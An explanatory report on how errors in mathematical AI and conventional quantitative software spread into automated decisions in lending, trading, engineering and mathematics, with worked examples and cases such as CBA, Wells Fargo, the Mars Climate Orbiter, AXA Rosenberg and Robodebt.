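# Mathematical AI in automated decisions: how errors arise and spread in finance, engineering and science

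## How a calculation becomes an automated decision

Mathematical AI is artificial intelligence whose output is a number, a formula, a proof, a design or a piece of numerical code. Banks use it to estimate whether borrowers will repay, engineers to predict how a part will behave before it is built, and scientists to analyse data and write proofs. Often the output leads directly to an action that no person has individually approved. This is called an automated decision. For example, a lender's website may use rules written by staff to refuse a loan seconds after someone applies, without any employee reviewing the application.

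A wrong output causes damage only when a person or another program acts on it. How much damage it causes depends on many things besides the mathematics.

### Four kinds of mathematical AI

A learned statistical model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Credit scoring is a familiar example. A surrogate model is a learned model that replaces a slower simulation of a physical system. A car designer who reshapes a bonnet might wait hours for an airflow simulation to calculate the new drag, while a surrogate trained on earlier simulations estimates it in seconds.

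A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces its answers, including formulas and code, by repeating that prediction. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a mortgage is using a language model as mathematical AI. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code interpreter or a payment system, and chooses each step based on the result of the last.

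The fourth kind, the prover, writes proofs. A programmer might use one to prove that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order, whereas ordinary testing covers only the lists somebody tried. Provers often work with a proof assistant, such as Lean, which is a program that checks proofs written in its formal language. It checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and a small core of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check.

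Being right means something different for each of these. A bank that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 10% learns almost nothing about its model when she repays. To test the estimate, it needs a large group of such borrowers, about a tenth of whom should default. An engineer who doubts a surrogate model can run the slow simulation and compare the results. A mortgage payment has one correct value. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is valid, but the statement proved may not be the one intended.

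### From question to action

Take a bank that is considering a three-year loan of $13,000. The figures for this loan are invented.

An automated lending decision starts with a question, and the bank can ask the wrong one. Asking which loans make money is different from asking which borrowers can afford the repayments, because a lender that charges enough interest can profit from a group in which many people struggle. Australian law, for example, requires lenders to consider whether borrowers can afford the repayments. A model that predicts profit perfectly doesn't help with that, and checking the arithmetic later won't reveal the mistake.

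The next step is to write the specification, the exact statement of what the system must calculate, with its units, assumptions and range of use. A specification might define the output as the probability of default within twelve months, although the loan runs for three years. A borrower with a 2% chance of defaulting in each year she is still paying has a chance of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of defaulting over the whole loan.

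The derivation turns the specification into formulas. Suppose the bank earns $600 after its own costs if the borrower repays and loses $11,400 if she defaults. If her probability of default is *p*, the bank gains on average when 600(1 − *p*) > 11,400*p*, so *p* must be below 600/12,000, or 5%. The borrower above therefore meets the limit if the bank uses her one-year default probability, but not if it uses her three-year one. The derivation can also introduce errors of its own. An analyst who drops the factor (1 − *p*) gets a limit of 5.3%, which is close enough to 5% that the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

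For *p* itself, let the bank use a simple learned formula. If *d* is the share of income that goes on housing, living costs and the new repayment, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 4*d*)).

An applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,400 in rent, spends $1,000 on living costs and would repay $400. Her *d* is 0.70 and her *p* is 10%, so the bank should refuse the loan.

Programmers then turn the calculation into code, and they can introduce errors. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), a programming error in the calculator that assessed some applications for personal overdrafts replaced customers' declared housing expenses with $0, and their living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much too low. The Australian financial regulator ASIC reported in *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016) that between July 2011 and September 2015 the bank approved 9,577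 customers it would otherwise have declined, and gave 1,152 others higher limits. Some of these customers had declared expenses larger than their income.

ASIC does not mention AI, and the calculator appears to be conventional software, so the case is not evidence of how often learned models fail. But a wrong input could lead to a wrong decision through a learned model in the same way. If the rent is wrongly entered as $0 in the formula above, *d* falls to 0.35 and *p* to 2.7%, and the bank lends, even though the formula has worked exactly as its designers intended.

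The number still has to be passed to the program that acts on it. If one system stores 10% as 0.10 and the next reads 0.10 as a percentage, the applicant wrongly passes a 5% limit. The number can also be out of date if borrowers have changed since the model was trained. At the last stage, when the bank acts on the number, it can misuse a sound one by applying the 5% limit to mortgages, even though the limit wasn't derived for them. Regulators use the term "model risk" for both wrong models and misused ones.

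### Advice, approval and automatic action

A default probability can lead to a loan or a refusal in three ways: a person may treat it as advice and decide for herself, the system may propose a decision for a person to approve, or the system may act alone. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) scores these 0, 0.5 and 1 for decision authority. It adds two more scales, for how little people can override the system and how slowly they detect its failures. It takes the highest of the three scores as the level of automation, because a high score on any one scale means a failure can go unchecked. By that measure, a lending system is highly automated if a faulty score would go unnoticed for years, even if a loan officer formally makes every decision.

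An older scheme, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. A credit score automates the analysis and nominally leaves the choice to the lender.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what that division is worth in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court had found that a low score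 led banks to refuse in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held, producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law, since it played a determining role in the granting of credit. The judges also saw a gap in any other reading: the company that could explain the number would have made no decision, and the bank that made the decision could not explain the number. The second half of that matters to anyone who has to check an output, because a loan officer who sees only a score has no derivation to examine. (The ruling concerns statistical scoring in general and does not turn on whether SCHUFA used AI.)

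Bank staff who refuse almost everyone with a low score may still be using their judgement, since an accurate score should settle most cases. A better test is how often they overrule a wrong score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Psychologists call this automation bias. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume automation by default. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro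 and Ziemke likewise argue that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident. One experiment on radiologists can't establish how often loan officers, or people in general, accept wrong outputs, but a signature on a decision is weak evidence that anybody checked it.

### What an error costs on average

Srivastava and Sah put the level of automation into a formula for expected loss, the average loss per decision over many decisions:

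expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × expected severity of the harm.

Improving the model lowers the first factor. Review, limits and stop buttons lower the second. The third reflects what is at stake.

The derivation is short and depends mainly on three assumptions. First, a decision that does no harm causes no loss, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. Second, harm can follow only from a failure, so the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability that a failure leads to harm. Third, the failure rate does not depend on how much the organisation has automated. Srivastava and Sah show that the probability that a failure leads to harm equals the chance that the system carries out a failed output, which engineers can measure. This equality holds only if every failed output that takes effect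 does harm. Lending does not meet that condition, because when a faulty program approves applicants with a true default probability of 10%, nine in ten of them will repay.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later paper by the first of the two authors, loosens some of this. It lets the failure rate depend on the whole configured system. It also accounts separately for harm from correct behaviour and harm from misuse, since a system can meet every claim made for it and still hurt people. Srivastava calls the formula an identity under stated definitions and "not a validated loss forecasting model".

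That warning also applies to the original paper, which presents a theory and leaves testing to future work. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty release of conventional trading software. The paper assumes a harm factor of 0.9 and a maximum exposure of $500 million, then divides the loss by their product to get a failure probability of 0.98 per release. A single loss can't establish that probability, which taken literally would mean that almost every release at the firm failed. The formula helps identify which part of a risk a safeguard acts on, but the numbers have to come from another source.

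Suppose a system fails in 1% of decisions, and each failure that gets past human review costs $1 million. If reviewers miss 20% of failures, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $2,000 per decision. If they miss 90%, it is $9,000, even though the model is equally accurate. Automation bias makes the 20% figure doubtful, because reviewers who approve nearly everything will miss most failures. Srivastava would give credit for human review only after someone has planted known errors in a realistic workload and counted how many the reviewers catch. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than 10%, provided the trials are independent and typical of the real work.

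In their own invented lending example, Srivastava and Sah keep the volume at 1,000 applications a month with and without heavy automation. In practice a firm often automates in order to decide more cases. Suppose the reviewers could manage 50 decisions a month and the automated system makes 1,000:

| Arrangement | Decisions a month | Failures that get through | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
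| Working review | 50 | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| No effective review, same volume | 50 | 0.45 | $450,000 |
| No effective review, full volume | 1,000 | 9 | $9,000,000 |

The loss per decision rose 4.5 times and the monthly loss 90 times. To bring the monthly loss back to $100,000 by improving the model alone, the developers would have to cut the failure rate from 1% to about 0.011%, or one decision in 9,000. Automating could still be worthwhile, because the extra decisions presumably earn money as well.

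### What makes an error large

An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or come all at once. If the failures in the last row of the table are independent, the firm loses roughly $9 million in a typical month, give or take $3 million. If they have a common cause, the model might instead be right about every case in 99 months out of 100 and wrong about all 1,000 in the other. The expected loss is still $9 million a month, but the bad month costs $900 million. Firms that buy the same score can also suffer losses at the same time, because they share its errors. Srivastava therefore asks for a severe scenario alongside the expected loss, even when the average is favourable.

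The number of wrong actions an automated system takes is the rate at which it takes them multiplied by the time before somebody stops it. Knight Capital is an extreme case of speed, with losses of almost $10 million a minute, while the US bank Wells Fargo is an extreme case of late detection. From March 2010 to April 2018, the bank's underwriting tool overestimated attorneys' fees for homeowners facing foreclosure, which led it to refuse 870 customers a loan modification or repayment plan for which they should have qualified (Fortune, 2018). Fortune calls this a calculation error and does not mention AI.

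The 870 refusals over eight years averaged about nine a month, few enough to go unnoticed at a large bank. The error may also have been harder to notice because it led the bank to refuse applicants wrongly rather than approve them wrongly. Borrowers whom a bank wrongly approves sometimes default and draw attention to the error, as at CBA, though the error there still ran for four years. A homeowner whom the bank wrongly refuses can't show that she could have kept up the new payments, and the refusal looks correct if she then loses the house.

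About 545 of the 870 cases ended in foreclosure. CBA could undo part of its mistake by writing off some A$2.5 million in overdrafts, but a bank cannot easily return a house it has sold to someone else. Srivastava sorts the actions of AI agents by how reversible they are: those with no outside effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those people can reverse with effort or compensation, and those nobody can reverse. He treats any irreversible outcome as high-consequence before considering safeguards, so a good review process does not move a foreclosure into a milder class.

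## Finding where models already decide in finance, engineering and science

An organisation has to find the model outputs it relies on before it can check them. Its own list of approved models is a poor place to start, because such lists are incomplete. In a survey of 300 banking leaders described in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% said that their bank had at least one language model outside formal governance. SAS, which helped to produce the survey, sells risk software to banks and benefits if the problem looks large. Other models come inside suppliers' products, so Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary on advice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tells firms to map the AI their service providers depend on as well as their own.

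Starting from actions and working backwards is safer. A bank, for example, refuses loans, blocks payments and sends orders to an exchange. For each kind of action, the person drawing up the inventory finds the number or message that triggered it and the program that produced that number or message. If the source is a model, she records what the model outputs, what acts on the output, how fast, who can stop it and whether anyone can undo the action. The table gives these details for eight uses. The entries for fraud checks, order execution and margin describe common practice, which varies between firms.

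| Use | Output | What acts on it | How fast | Who can stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score (statistical model) | Estimated chance of repayment | A bank, which usually refuses if the score is low | Seconds to days | A loan officer who overrules the score | The bank can reconsider, but the applicant may have lost the purchase |
| Card fraud check (often a learned model) | Estimated chance of fraud | The payment system | While the customer waits | Fraud staff, usually afterwards | The customer can retry; money paid to a thief is hard to recover |
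| Order execution (mostly conventional software) | Size, price and timing of each order | The exchange | Milliseconds to seconds | Traders and automatic limits | Rarely |
| Margin (mostly conventional software) | Collateral a customer must hold | The broker's system, which may sell her holdings | Minutes to a day | The broker's risk staff | The broker can return collateral but not reverse a sale |
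| Trading contest (language-model agents) | Orders to buy and sell | A trading platform | 1,418 trades in two weeks by one model | The organiser | No |
| European weather forecast (learned model) | Temperature, wind and other values worldwide | Forecasters and customers' programs | Every six hours | Forecasters, who also have a physics-based forecast | A new forecast replaces it, but actions already taken may stand |
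| Data-centre cooling at Google (learned model) | Settings for cooling equipment | A local control system | Every five minutes | Operators, at any time | Usually, by restoring the old settings |
| OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts (language model) | Proofs | Mathematicians who build on them | Days to years | OpenAI, by withdrawing a manuscript | Only if others trace and redo what depended on it |

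A fast system leaves people little time to stop it. If operators need an hour to notice a fault, a cooling system that acts every five minutes will have taken 12 wrong actions, while a payment system that checks 100 payments a second could have misjudged 360,000. Naming someone in the "who can stop it" column also helps little unless that person has the means to stop the system. In the survey that IT-Online describes, 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses preset limits.

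An inventory of automated decisions needs an order of priority. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes sorting decisions first by how much harm they can do and how hard they are to reverse, and then by how well somebody can independently verify the output. He would allow automatic execution only where the stakes are low, the action is reversible and the verification is strong. He would leave decisions to people where the stakes are high and the verification is weak. This is one author's synthesis and not a standard, and practice in finance has never closely matched it. Completed trades normally can't be reversed, yet firms have let software place orders for decades, relying on the small size of each order and on limits outside the program. The scheme also omits speed, so the inventory has to record it separately.

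### Finance: old automation and new agents

Much of the automation in finance is older than language models. When a fund manager decides to buy a million shares, an execution program splits the purchase into small orders and chooses when to send each one. No person approves the individual orders. A fraud check has to approve or refuse a card payment in the moment before the shop completes the sale. Brokers demand collateral, called margin, from customers who trade with borrowed money. If a customer falls short, the broker's system may sell her holdings without asking. These systems belong in an inventory of automated decisions even when their formulas are conventional.

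The best adoption figures for finance come from the joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, most recently the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the survey found that 2% of firms have "broadly autonomous" agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. News reports repeat this figure, but only 105 firms answered the detailed questions, so 2% is about two firms.

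In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms said that 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. The 2% in the 2026 edition is a share of firms rather than of uses, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stood still between 2024 and 2026.

Neither figure gives the share of decisions that AI makes alone. A fraud system that judges millions of payments counts as one use, and so does a tool that one analyst opens twice a week. Counting firms also hides differences in scale. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated most important. The two firms with autonomous agents could account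 for a much larger share of AI use if they are among those ten.

The 2% also understates automation in the ordinary sense. DIGIT reports that 46% of the firms had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. (Firms could report several kinds, so the percentages overlap.) Agents that act within rules are making automated decisions, however narrow the rules. Advice was still the most common use, with 80% of firms using agents to support decisions. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

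The survey has other limits. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that its results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and that both the respondents and the questions changed after 2024. Lewis Silkin reports that generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of reported AI systems in 2026. In 2024 the nearest category, foundation models, made up 17% of reported uses, and the most common type was gradient boosting, a learned statistical method that adds together many small decision trees. Language models have clearly spread, and this looks like the largest shift, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the respondents, questions and categories differ. The growth has also been greatest in operations and IT, so it is weak evidence about credit decisions.

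Large trading firms have kept language models from making the final decision on trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英国央行调查* (2026). This does not rule out automatic order execution, in which a person still chooses what to buy. The Bank of England has nevertheless begun working with other authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

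Individual traders face fewer restrictions. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes people who connect a language model to a trading account and let it buy and sell. It names four exchanges, including Kraken and Polymarket, that have opened interfaces for such agents. One software engineer's agent returned about 7% over 30 days in a simulated account, against 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, but fell by as much as 22% during that period. There is no reliable count of how many people do this with real money, and those who post their results online have a strong incentive to post the good ones.

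### What the Alpha Arena contests can show

The best-known public test of language models as traders is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, each received $10,000 in each of four contests and traded American technology stocks for two weeks. One contest had the models trade defensively, another gave them data on their rivals' performance, and another used high leverage (trading with borrowed money). Together they lost about a third of the $320,000. Six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest that provided rivals' performance. It made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

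Frequent trading is expensive even when the forecasts are no worse than chance. If every trade had been for $2,000 and had cost 0.05% in fees and price differences, trading costs would have taken $1,418, or 14%, of Qwen's stake and 1.6% of Grok's. These costs are hypothetical, but they show how a model could lose a lot of money without mispredicting the direction of prices.

Two weeks is far too short to measure skill. Suppose a trader has the skill to beat the market by 10% a year on average, and her returns have a standard deviation of 30% a year. Over two weeks her skill adds about 0.4%, while luck typically moves the result by about 6% in either direction. She would need about 36 years of results before her average advantage stood two standard errors above zero. The 32 results also provide less information than 32 separate experiments would, because the same eight models traded the same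 kind of stock for only a short time.

The existence of winners is even weaker evidence of skill. Bloomberg cites a blog, Flat Circle, that followed 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each. If each of eight models had an independent 19% chance of a profit, the rate in Alpha Arena, at least one would make money in 81% of contests. The median model's result depends less on luck, and it was profitable in only two of the 11.

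The contests may also understate what the models can do. The agents had no access to the private research that hedge funds buy, and they traded on worse terms. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, says language models need a lot of supporting software and data to have a chance, though his firm sells a system for building trading agents. On a narrower task, another company found that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Alpha Arena is therefore reasonable evidence against letting a general-purpose model trade unsupervised, but it doesn't reliably show which model trades best or what a professional firm could build.

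### Engineering: who turns a forecast into an action

Engineering has no comparable survey, so the evidence comes mostly from operators describing their own systems. The most advanced publicly known use is in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services, put a learned forecasting model into operation in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed that December. Both continued to run physics-based models alongside, and ECMWF has reported that its learned model does better on many measures. The learned model still needs a starting estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF produces with its conventional system.

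A weather service such as ECMWF issues forecasts as advice, but it doesn't know everything its customers do with them. An electricity company might feed a wind forecast into a program that buys and sells power automatically, making the forecast part of an automated decision. An inventory of where models make decisions would miss this if it covered only the suppliers of forecasts. Britain's electricity system operator has used learned forecasts of solar power in its control room, but engineers there decide what to do about a predicted shortfall.

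Google's data centres use a system of learned models to predict how different cooling settings will affect energy use. At first the system recommended settings to the operators. In 2018 Google announced that it had let the system apply its choices directly, every five minutes, after a local control system had checked them against safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time. This is a documented use of mathematical AI in an automated decision, although the document is Google's own and doesn't show how many other industrial plants work this way.

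In design work, a model's output usually comes long before any irreversible step. Google has said that it used a learned system, AlphaChip, to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI chips, though other researchers have disputed whether it beats existing tools. Engineers and conventional checking programs examine a layout before a factory makes the chip, so a poor layout delays the project unless all of them miss the fault. Surrogate models are also followed by a check when an engineer uses one to discard weak shapes and then simulates the rest in full. If she skips the full simulation, the surrogate's output effectively determines whether the part is approved.

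No reliable figure exists for how often that happens. Software companies sell tools that train surrogates on a manufacturer's old simulations, but a sale or a press release about a partnership doesn't show that anyone has built a part relying only on a surrogate's prediction. To confirm that, an inspector would need the part's design records, including which simulations the engineers ran after the surrogate made its prediction. In aviation, autopilots clearly act by themselves, but airliners' flight controls run on conventional software, so their long record provides little evidence about learned models.

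### Science: proofs that arrive faster than anyone can read them

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and the CMS experiment can keep only a small fraction of the data. Electronics select what to keep within a few millionths of a second, and since 2024 they have included a learned model that picks out unusual collisions. Data that every filter rejects is permanently lost. Nobody has a reliable count of how often scientists use models for ordinary data analysis, because a scientist who asks a language model to write her analysis code leaves no public trace unless she mentions it.

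Proofs are easier to count because their authors publish them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased language model produced them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of computing per result on average. The company published the results it judged significant enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on the release, but that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

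About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean that a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 156 have a Lean version and 216 don't. An OpenAI representative said soon after the release that the company had published about half the results without full verification, which differs slightly from the Lean figures.

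The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the sign error behind the withdrawals.

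Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that isn't its error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and nobody knows how many errors remain in manuscripts that no expert has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model's successes alone can't show how reliable it is, particularly if it sometimes produced convincing proofs of false statements and OpenAI noticed only some of them.

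Poor writing slows reviewers down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

A year before the release, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich described almost exactly this situation in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). He imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them right and one with a subtle error, perhaps a misplaced minus sign. He would not rely on it. Since he couldn't tell which paper was wrong, he would have to check all 100 before building on any, and checking research can be nearly as hard as doing it. He would rather have an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a computer-verified proof and a formal statement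 he could read himself.

Human mathematicians also publish errors, perhaps in more than one paper in 100. Kontorovich accepts this, but he says that readers of human papers have clues, such as how carefully an author treats the awkward cases. When a single AI writes every paper in the same manner, those clues no longer help readers tell good work from bad. He also claims that even an accuracy of 99.999% would leave the tool unusable. That seems too strong, because a mathematician who wants one theorem needs to check only that theorem and whatever it depends on.

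His argument is stronger when results depend on one another. A paper that uses ten unchecked theorems, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has a 9.6% chance of relying on at least one false result. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error.

OpenAI had come closer to Kontorovich's preferred arrangement earlier in 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a Lean certificate for each result. But experts who read the results found that two of the most exciting used existing ideas without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. Lean cannot check whether a proof's ideas are new. A certificate may also be for a different argument from the one in the paper, as researchers found with OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

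Outsiders cannot check some claims. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had settled part of another famous problem, on the Yang-Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. In an inventory this counts as an announcement, because no outside mathematician can use or verify the proof.

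People use the published results before anyone has finished checking them. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed an interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had let him avoid some technical difficulties in his own work. The proof had not yet passed review, and Kim did not know whether anybody understood it.

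## Writing down what is to be calculated, with its units and assumptions

A program can carry out every step of a calculation correctly and still return the wrong quantity. Tests often miss this because the person who writes them usually understands the task the same way as the person who wrote the program. Suppose someone asks a language model for code that calculates the monthly payment on a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years at "6% a year". If the code divides 6% by 12, the payment is $1,798.65. If it treats 6% as the yearly rate after monthly compounding, the payment is $1,768.11. Both calculations are correct, but at most one matches the contract. If the same model then writes the tests, they may well use the same interpretation of "6% a year" as the code, which will then pass.

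More test data doesn't reveal a mistake in the specification if the data repeat that mistake. The bank in the lending example needed the chance of default over three years, but its specification covered only twelve months. If the bank tests the model against defaults within twelve months, the model will appear accurate, however many borrowers the test includes.

The specification gap is the difference between what people want calculated and what the specification literally describes. Tests derived from the specification cannot find this gap. A program can also depart from a correct specification. Tests would catch that error, provided the testers base them on the specification and not on the program.

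### What a specification must fix

For the bank's three-year loan, a usable specification would settle at least the following points.

| What to fix | Wording for the loan | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability that the borrower falls 90 days behind on this loan | One team counts any late payment as a default, another only loans the bank has written off |
| Units | A fraction between 0 and 1 | The next program reads 0.10 as 0.10% |
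| Time base | From the day the bank pays out the loan to the last repayment, three years later | The model predicts only the first year |
| Range of validity | Personal loans of $1,000 to $20,000 | Staff use the score for mortgages |
| Missing values | If the rent is blank, stop and ask; accept $0 only if the applicant entered it | The program treats a blank as no rent |
| What to optimise | Average profit, counting only loans the borrower can afford | The model favours people who struggle but pay a lot of interest |

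The time base also matters when a program combines numbers from different moments. A token called cbETH represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that its owner has deposited to earn rewards. On the lending platform Morpho, people could borrow ether against cbETH up to 94.5% of the collateral's value. Above that limit, others can liquidate the loan by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral in exchange. In March 2025, three positions lost about 14 ether through liquidation because the prices of cbETH and ether had updated at different times, according to the platform's explanation in the forum thread *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*. For example, if a borrower owes 94% of her collateral's value and ether's price rises by 1% before the cbETH price updates, she briefly appears to owe 94.9%, because the program calculates a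 wrong ratio from two prices that were each correct when measured.

### Errors of scale at NASA and AXA Rosenberg

The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998, regularly fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels. Each firing also changed its course a little, so the navigators needed to know the impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The specification required newton-seconds, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground supplied pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds. An impulse of 10 pound-seconds changes the velocity of a 629-kilogram spacecraft by about 7.1 centimetres per second, but reading the 10 as newton-seconds gives a change of only 1.6 centimetres per second.

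The firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over the nine-month flight. The navigators were aiming to pass 226 km above Mars, but the spacecraft came within about 57 km, and it couldn't survive below 80 km. The loss cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

The specification was right in this case, but people didn't use it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) blames both the programmers and the testers for this. The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end.

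Formatting errors made the thruster files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them, in April 1999, the navigators saw that the files understated the effect of the firings. They couldn't easily measure by how much, because radio tracking showed motion only towards or away from Earth and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The spacecraft also calculated the velocity changes itself, in the correct units, and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of numbers would have given a ratio of about 4.45 every time, and a constant ratio suggests a unit error rather than noisy measurements.

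The orbiter's software was conventional, and so was the quantitative investment model that AXA Rosenberg used to manage its clients' money. The model's optimiser chose portfolios by weighing expected returns against several kinds of risk. According to the February 2011 order of the SEC, the American securities regulator, the optimiser received some risk figures as decimals and others as percentages, and did not convert them to the same scale.

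In an invented example, portfolio A has an expected return of 8% and a penalty of 4 percentage points for depending heavily on one industry, while portfolio B has an expected return of 7% and a penalty of 1 point. After subtracting the penalties, the optimiser should score A at 4 and B at 6, and so rank B first. If the penalties are supplied as 0.04 and 0.01 but the optimiser treats them as percentages, A scores 7.96 and B scores 6.99, so it ranks A first. The risk penalties then have almost no effect on the scores, which is consistent with the SEC's finding, reported in PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*, that the AXA Rosenberg error disabled a key component for managing risk.

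A bad portfolio is harder to recognise as a mistake than a negative weight for a bridge. The error entered the model in 2007, and poor returns over the next two years were easy to blame on the financial crisis. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* reports that Rosenberg, who had created the model, learned of the error in June 2009 but told others not to reveal it or fix it immediately. That October he told a board meeting that the model had no significant errors, according to Financial Planning's *Barr Rosenberg Charged with Fraud in Risk Model Case*. The firm told SEC examiners about the error in March 2010 and its clients in April.

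The clients lost $217 million. The firm repaid them and paid a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid another $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes these cases as the agency's first enforcement actions arising from errors in a quantitative investment model. The charges concerned the concealment, so the case provides little evidence of how often such models contain scaling errors that their owners find and quietly correct.

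### Averaged income in Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, run in various forms from 2015 to 2019, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so the quantity to be calculated was the overpayment in each fortnight. But the tax office held only the total income an employer had declared for a longer period. If a recipient did not respond or could not explain a discrepancy, the benefits agency divided that total evenly among the fortnights, according to passages from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

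Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, and that it suited students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Suppose a student receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from July to December and earns nothing. She then graduates, leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight from January to June. Her employer declares $26,000 for the tax year, which runs from July to June, so averaging gives $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received it. The system calculates a debt of $5,850, though she owes nothing.

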